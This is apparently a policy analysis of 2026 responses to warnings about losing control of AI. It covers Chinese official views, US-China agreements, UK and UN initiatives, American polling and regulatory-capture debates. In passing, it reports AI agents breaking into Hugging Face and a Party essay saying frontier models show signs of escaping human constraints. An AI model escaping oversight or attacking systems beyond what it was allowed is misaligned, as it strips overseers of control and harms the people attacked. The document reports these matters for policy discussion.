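Chinese officials dismissed some of the September warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In an earlier column for The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), she writes that the government has a more immediate fear, that people will use AI to tear society apart.

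Despite their suspicion, they did not ignore the danger. The state-owned Global Times reported the Anthropic researchers' fear that AI could destroy humanity, in an article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), China had published a safety framework covering "loss of control" in 2024 and expanded it in 2025. Officials were turning its principles into rules meant to keep users in charge of what AI agents do. Thorbecke reports that a government framework also contained a warning about a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, which sounds much like recursive self-improvement. On November 3, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

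In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to the essay, in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. Hubinger and Amodei make a similar argument about losing control of AI.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026), who collected reactions to the essay in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. jacquesthibs adds that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", and that the essay does not call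 for slowing down.

The essay is good evidence that people can raise the possibility of extinction in official Chinese debate, since the editors of a Party journal are unlikely to print an idea the leadership considers absurd. It is much weaker evidence about what China would do. Chinese companies show no sign of slowing down. The lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the same post, jacquesthibs suggests that these companies now expect human-level AI but not superintelligence, which might explain why they are less afraid.

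China's willingness is therefore uncertain, and American policy affects it. Export controls on chips lengthen the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to slow down. They also support the Chinese suspicion that safety is an excuse for holding China back. Amodei wants to keep the controls during talks, partly because China might have less reason to negotiate without them. But Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). People who support both the controls and a joint slowdown have to hope that pressure gets China to negotiate before it convinces Chinese leaders that the talks are a trick.

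### Whether anyone could check

Even a sincere agreement would need verification, because each government would worry that the other was cheating. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. The historian Sebastian Mallaby, Demis Hassabis's biographer, has proposed an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, but compliance would be harder to verify because a model is a computer file, which inspectors can't measure the way they measure uranium.

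The computers that train an AI model are easier to find than the model itself. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, but only a few companies have enough chips to train one near the frontier. Satellites can spot large data centers, and governments can track chip sales and electricity use. The first American and Soviet arms agreements limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. A limit on computing power in one place might work similarly.

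A limit on what companies do with that computing power would be much harder to enforce. From outside, a data center training a forbidden model may look like one answering customers' questions. Outsiders can test the open-weight models that Chinese labs publish, but not unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside labs in the United States, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to let the other's inspectors in. The claim that nobody can verify a slowdown is too strong, but nobody has shown how to verify the kind that Amodei wants.

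### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May but signed nothing. In a July statement carried by Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it was willing to implement the presidents' "important consensus" on AI, but did not describe it. In September, American and Chinese officials held what Roytburg calls their first AI dialogue, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. On the morning of his talks with Xi in Washington, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said China felt the same way. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduces the post.

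Two days later, both governments published agreements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) places them seventh on its list. The two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet contains the same two items, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It adds that the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses the term "AI".

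When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Voice of America did not find that agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

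| Agreement | Form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | In writing, from both governments | Any duty to decide or do something |
| Communication channel for AI incidents (September) | In writing, from both governments | A definition of an incident; what each side must tell the other |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remark to reporters | Any content |
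| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's remark on television | A written text; a way to check |

The incident channel is the most useful of these. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese bank the way they broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

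None of the four agreements would slow AI development. The military one, if it exists, covers soldiers' use of AI and would not apply to a lab training its next model. The September documents are evidence against the claim that China will never talk, because both governments put their names to them. But they provide almost no evidence that China or the United States would accept a limit.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

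Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has gone further than either president. In September he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, writes that he is offering Britain as an honest broker.

On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI. He warned that AI could reach a point where it improves itself without human direction, in ways people might not be able to understand or control. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier.

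Burnham also had the government's AI Security Institute publish a letter it had sent him. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Their assessment closely matches what Hubinger and Pachocki had said about their own companies, although these officials have no AI product to sell.

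*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

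The middle two are ordinary regulation, and American companies have already promised versions of them. The first is far more demanding than it looks, because no frontier model meets it today if the institute is right that nobody knows how to ensure that a model does what its developers intend. Read literally, it would stop frontier development. Governments will more likely turn it into rules for monitoring models and shutting them down, and the strength of the compact will depend on those rules. The institute has promised details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

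The G20 normally works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could weaken the text or block it. Burnham hasn't committed to a British AI law. He indicated that international principles should come before the AI bill that a parliamentary committee requested in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

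On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't compel them to do so, and his term ends on December 31, 2026, so a successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

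On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

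The alerts could be valuable if companies send them promptly, because hearing about July's warning signs at OpenAI might have helped other labs. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets a signer decide a test isn't appropriate, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more to outside evaluators in September. The call also does little to answer the China objection, because neither of the two countries that matter most to that objection has signed.

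### Extinction or oversight

Foreign leaders mostly accepted that people could lose control of AI, but did not endorse the warning that everyone might die. Burnham spoke of a dangerous tipping point, but his office's statement does not mention extinction. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, which could reflect a fear of extinction or an ordinary worry about faulty machines or political instability. Guterres said in 2023 that the world should take developers' warnings of an existential threat seriously, though his November appeal was for oversight. A government could support the Paris Call's promises, which concern testing and incidents, even if it thought extinction impossible.

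The *Qiushi* essay is the clearest exception, and it appeared in China, the country Americans most often cite as the reason not to slow down. Its language about human survival is stronger than anything Burnham or Guterres said in November, and far stronger than Trump's. But like the Manchester Compact and the Paris Call, it does not ask any developer to slow down.

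## What the public thinks

In polls from the autumn of 2026, most Americans said that AI was developing too fast, and most said they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Far fewer said they expected this danger to materialize or considered it a priority when voting.

### The polls after Coxon's resignation

Public First, a London firm that polls for Politico, questioned Americans online from September 13 to 15, just after Coxon left Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) gives most of the results, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds some detail. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) followed on September 18, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) on September 30. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated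 Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, released results on October 8, which *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes.

Two other polls surveyed only voters. One, *Trump and AI* (2026), ran in mid-September. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos finished the other on October 5, and SunMedia's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅* (2026) summarizes it.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
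|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September 13–15; 2,064 adults; ±2.2 points | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Politico | Same | Pause because AI is "good enough", or keep building for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% keep building |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16; 1,007 likely voters; ±4.0 points | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
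| CBS News | Released September 18; Americans nationwide | Pace of development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults; ±2.9 points | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30; adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
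| Quinnipiac | Same | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | Same | What US AI companies should do (four options) | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to October 5; registered voters | Worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% worried |

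The margins of error cover only chance differences in who was sampled. The wording of a question can change the result by much more. For example, Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asked about society instead and found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, while 52% thought it does equal amounts of both. Many people apparently have mixed feelings and will say so if a poll offers that option.

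### Concern, belief and priority

Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone can say they are very concerned, just as people worry about house fires without expecting one. So Quinnipiac's 73% is not the share of Americans who expect extinction. It includes people who share Hubinger's estimate, and probably many who think he is much too pessimistic but still want someone to look into the risk.

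Public First's question comes closer to measuring belief, because people had to judge the size of the risk. 63% called it at least moderate, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning, and one person might use it for 2% and another for 40%. The 17% who answered "almost certain" seem far gloomier than Hubinger, who thinks humanity will most likely survive the next decade. Some of them may have meant only the much weaker claim that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity.

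Fewer people say extinction is likely. The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The poll was taken before the attack on Hugging Face, so the share may have been higher by the autumn.

Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two top issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. This implies that only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue, so most of those who named AI must have had other reasons.

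It is strange to believe that everyone will probably die and still vote based on grocery prices. Some of these voters may believe that no candidate can do anything about it. Others may have first considered the question when a pollster asked, and given an answer that doesn't affect the rest of their lives. Either way, a politician who expected the 27% to be a large bloc of single-issue voters would have been disappointed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI is an important consideration but is not, and should not be, the issue most Americans care about most.

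More people worry about jobs than about extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), big companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), said he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

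People who fear an AI catastrophe often have a different one in mind from the one Hubinger described. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, covered by Android Central (2025), found that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". People who believe that can't consistently fear superintelligence, though they can still fear an engineered plague. The polls are therefore good evidence that Americans think AI is dangerous, but weak evidence that they accept the argument about losing control of it.

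### Slowing down or stopping

Support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First reported only two positions, pausing and continuing, and 48% chose the pause. Some of that 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if they could.

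Support is higher still when people judge a pause by itself. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have agreed with both. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and has an interest in high numbers, but people in polls often agree with several policies that no government could carry out at once.

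When people have to choose, they tend to pick the middle option. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on polling in June, reports that voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute is an advocacy group too, but its result agrees with those of Quinnipiac and CBS News, which are not.

The 86% who support independent safety standards are the best evidence in these polls of public support for a policy, because the question mentioned a downside. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 81% chose safety, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). But falling behind China is a more specific downside than losing a place "at the forefront", and mentioning it might change some people's answers.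 Slightly fewer than half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with countries like China should be a high priority for the government's approach to AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

A slowdown that includes China would also require international cooperation. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, they split 51% to 49%.

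### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Most of the fear that pollsters measured a week or two after the September warnings probably existed before them, even though the warnings reached an enormous audience.

A question that Quinnipiac has repeated is the best test of whether public opinion changed. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the Hugging Face attack and the resignation, the figure was 53%, so pessimism clearly had not surged, though the two-point drop is too small to show a decline.

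Opinion on the pace of AI also looks stable. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64%, saying "too quickly" in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers, so among people with an opinion, the share who said "too quickly" was higher in February. The two pollsters asked different questions, so this doesn't prove that worry fell, but there is little sign that it rose.

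Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was developing too quickly, close to the 64% that AP-NORC found after the summer's events. Public First's April poll for Politico found only 44% (Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026)), so comparing that poll alone with AP-NORC's would misleadingly suggest a jump of 20 points.

Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life, so someone could have become much more afraid of extinction in September without changing their answer. YouGov has tracked fear of extinction more directly. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen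 since March of that year, again well before Coxon resigned.

The gap between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 does not measure how much worry increased. Quinnipiac's phrase, "could potentially threaten human survival", is much milder than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race", and more people will worry about the milder one.

There is some evidence that public opinion has changed recently. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covered a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four said technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half said slowing AI development would be good. Opposition to the government using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in the October poll, but much else happened in those 14 months.

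The public was therefore already worried about AI when the executives and researchers spoke up in September. Their warnings may have changed which danger people talked about. Pollsters would need to repeat YouGov's 2023 question in the same words to find out.

### Party, age and sex

Most Democrats and most Republicans worry that AI could destroy humanity, though the share is larger among Democrats. According to Landymore, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of this, as did 60% of Trump voters. Those who thought it almost certain were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

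Democrats and Republicans usually differ more on the pace of AI development and on policy than on the danger itself. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Reuters/Ipsos found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favored stricter government regulation. Harris voters preferred pausing development to continuing it by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, 44% to 40%. In a May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. The parties were closer on the simple choice between safety and innovation in *Trump and AI*, where 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety.

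This is roughly what one would expect if Republicans share the fear but trust regulators and treaties less. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to tell AP-NORC that economic growth and competition with China should be high priorities.

Ortutay and Sanders report that adults under 30 are more worried about the speed of AI than those aged 60 or over. In a January poll by Fox News (2026), 45% of voters under 30 felt AI had helped them and 28% felt it had harmed them, so bad experiences with AI do not explain the difference. Worry about jobs is a plausible explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) described Generation Z as the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, and people at the start of a career have the most years of work to lose.

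There is less evidence on how men's and women's views differ. The Express Tribune reports that Politico's poll found concern across gender groups. In Fox News' January poll, fathers (46%) and men under 45 (43%) were among the most likely to say AI had helped them, while nonwhite women (33%) and mothers (29%) were the most likely to feel harmed. These answers are about personal experience with AI, so they don't show that women are more afraid of extinction.

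### Distrust of executives who seem sincere

Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45% said they had no trust in them at all, 29% not much, 21% some and 3% a lot. Gallup found that people were also less likely than before to trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly.

In a Public First poll, about half of adults said that AI leaders who warn the technology could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

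These results are compatible. Coxon held both views, since he thought his former colleagues were truly afraid and were behaving irresponsibly anyway. People who believe that an executive is sincere about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone have good reason to distrust that executive for carrying on. That may be why so many people want independent standards. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations.

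Politico's result on the executives' sincerity suggests that the accusation that their warnings were advertising had persuaded only a minority by mid-September. It isn't evidence of what the executives actually think, because hardly any respondents had met one. It also doesn't show what people thought of the other suspicions, that the companies wanted to shut out rivals, form a cartel or escape financial trouble. Somebody could think Amodei's fear is genuine and still suspect that Anthropic would profit from his plan.

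### Protests and a lawsuit

Few people have protested publicly out of fear of extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a demonstration outside New York City Hall before a City Council hearing on AI safety. The caption describes "a small group of people" holding signs in favor of restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence has 50,000 signatures, but signing takes less effort than demonstrating.

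Data centers provoke more resistance, because they are built in particular communities. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% opposed new data center construction in their area and 21% supported it. By October, 56% of registered voters favored limits on building them, including 43% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders write that the issue was prominent in major midterm races. Neighbors mostly object to electricity bills and local disruption, but a county that refuses a permit still limits computing power. Voters who have never heard of AI alignment might therefore help bring about part of the slowdown that others want.

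On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

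Using the warnings as evidence is clever, but a statement about future models does not prove that a company is breaking the law now. The warnings do make it hard for a company to tell a judge that its product is obviously safe, because its chief executive has said in public that it might not be, and it would be embarrassing to reply that he was exaggerating.

The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, which California's main unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs. A catastrophe that has not happened has caused no such loss. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to fight the practice it is suing over, which may help the nonprofits. Even then, a judge would probably hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has declined to regulate.

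The companies could face lawsuits from people with opposing views on a slowdown. Chatbot subscribers had already sued several of them in September because the companies' leaders supported one.

### Voters and their leaders

Trump's rejection of a slowdown puts him at odds with most of the public and with many of his own voters. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. *Trump and AI* found lower disapproval, 52%, because 29% of likely voters were not sure. Among Republicans in that poll, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 42% were not sure, so at most 18% disapproved. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

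*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, which Senator Sanders wants to ban. Support was lower for the pause he also wants, at 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could choose a slowdown instead. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would require testing but let development continue, is probably the closest to what most voters say they want.

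Neither party has gained much from this. The Democrats won the midterms, but probably not because of AI. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither. In April, Fox News (2026) reported 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans on a similar question, but hardly anyone in that poll declined to choose a party.

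A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 54% of respondents were dissatisfied with how seriously Congress was taking AI. Lawmakers can tolerate this dissatisfaction as long as few people vote on the issue. Stewart, the teacher in Utah, wants AI regulated and is frustrated that Trump opposes it, but she told Ortutay and Sanders that she doubted the Democrats would do better. "You're all just sitting there," she said.

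## The claim that safety rules would shut out smaller rivals

A safety rule can protect the public and also protect established companies from new competitors. Critics on the right and the left suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want AI rules mainly to keep out competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen made this accusation in 2023, and many more people made it after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Whether it is true depends on how much the rules these companies have asked for would cost them, and how much they would gain from having fewer competitors.

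### Airlines, coal mines and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar each and gives five companies $20 million each. Each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while a customer who fought the rule would save only a dollar.

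Stigler thought industries especially want to control the entry of new rivals. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson uses the same example against the AI companies in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs. Say a rule adds $1 to the leading company's cost per unit and $3 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $2. The leader earns $1 more on each unit, and its rivals earn $1 less. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mine operators of agreeing on high wages for the whole industry. The large mines used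 more machines and fewer workers, so high wages hurt them less.

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added in 1983 that a rule often has both sincere supporters and supporters who profit from it. His example was the laws in the American South that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because legal sellers had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

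Yandle's theory is a good reason to check who gains from a rule, but it can't show whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. In the AI debate, the same person may be both Baptist and bootlegger. If Amodei sincerely fears extinction and Anthropic would profit from his plan, the profit doesn't prove his fear wrong. It is more useful to work out how a particular rule would affect Anthropic's rivals.

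### Costs, delays and exemptions

Fixed costs are the simplest way a rule can favor large companies. Suppose a new law requires tests, audits and staff that cost every AI developer $100 million a year, whatever its size. (Nobody has established what the proposed laws would cost.) The table compares a law that covers everyone with one that exempts companies earning less than $500 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
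|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $5 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $500 million | 20% | 20% |
| $400 million | 25% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the burden relative to size is a hundred times heavier for the company with $500 million in revenue than for the largest one. With the exemption, the smallest company has an advantage over all the others. But a business that grows from $499 million to $501 million suddenly owes $100 million, so it might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger company. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

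The exemption in the table resembles those in two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that Amodei praised both laws for applying only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said startups and smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". A company trying to keep startups out would not normally ask lawmakers to exempt them.

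However, Frazier reports that startups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the work. One plausible reason is that a bank or hospital might demand the same audits from a small supplier that the law requires of a large one. He also warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can favor established companies and thereby concentrate power, a danger Amodei himself wants to prevent.

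Spending is sometimes a better comparison than revenue, because a startup that tries to build a frontier model will probably spend far more than it earns. If the company with $500 million in revenue spends $5 billion of its investors' money on computing power, the hypothetical $100 million adds only 2% to its bill. The price of chips already keeps most startups away from the frontier, and the price of an audit would make little difference to them. Amodei's June proposal also used a computing-power threshold, so a startup that builds an app on another company's model would not have to pay for the tests.

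Approval delays are also harder on small companies. A large developer can keep selling its old model while it waits for a government to approve a new one, but a startup with a single product may have nothing to sell and must still pay its staff, so the length of the wait matters a great deal. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, writes that the Trump administration considered a system like the one for approving medicines before settling on voluntary reviews, and that it cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

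But a delay that applies only to the most capable models hurts the leading company. If a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and only the leader has to wait 30 days, its lead shrinks to three months. Amodei's November proposal that companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would mostly affect the companies in front.

### David Sacks's case

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has made the best-known version of the accusation. By September he was chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He was still advising Trump when he dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture.

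His reply to Amodei's September essay begins by pointing out that a company needs no one's permission to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, he wrote, and the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He told them to do so and to stop asking for anything in return, whether an antitrust waiver or an approval process that would supersede product liability. He thinks the threat of lawsuits and of losing customers already gives companies enough reason to be careful. He also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If the companies still insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

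Sacks developed the argument in an interview summarized by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He described the frontier as a duopoly, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead in market share, revenue growth and model ability. He said that making a safe product is a company's basic duty, and that the claim that only government can make AI safe looked like a way of bargaining with the government. He doesn't share the fear behind the proposals. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

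Sacks is right that no law stops a company from delaying its own models. Meta delayed Muse, and Anthropic announced some delays in November. His description of the market as a duopoly also makes his argument stronger than his critics tend to admit, because two companies can watch each other much more easily than twenty can. But the duopoly he describes is in sales, and Google, Meta and xAI also train large models. If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for a year, one of the others would probably take the lead.

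Liability has an advantage over audits if the main worry is shutting out startups. Erickson points out that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can easily afford, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A small company whose model hurts nobody might pay almost nothing. Liability also deters a startup less than it deters Google, because a startup with $50 million in the bank can't pay for $5 billion of damage. That is good for competition, but it is a problem if a small company can build something dangerous.

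Europe is about to test part of Sacks's approach. Constantin writes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. She presents this as the choice Sacks wants America to make. But the EU also has its AI Act, which places safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models before anyone gets hurt, so Europe is using liability alongside regulation.

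The suggestion that Anthropic wants an approval process to escape lawsuits has less support. In 2024 the company wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In a passage reproduced in the discussion of *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company asked them to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Sacks now says nearly the same thing. Anthropic later decided that liability was not enough, but it did not ask for liability to be removed. Its federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, says even the draft bill leaked in October kept companies' liability under state common law, and Amodei's November principles would let people sue a company that had followed the rules.

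### Who chooses the evaluators

Sacks's doubts about METR raise a different problem from compliance costs. If a law requires outside evaluators to inspect every lab, and the evaluators are friendly with one lab, that lab could get an easier inspection than its competitors.

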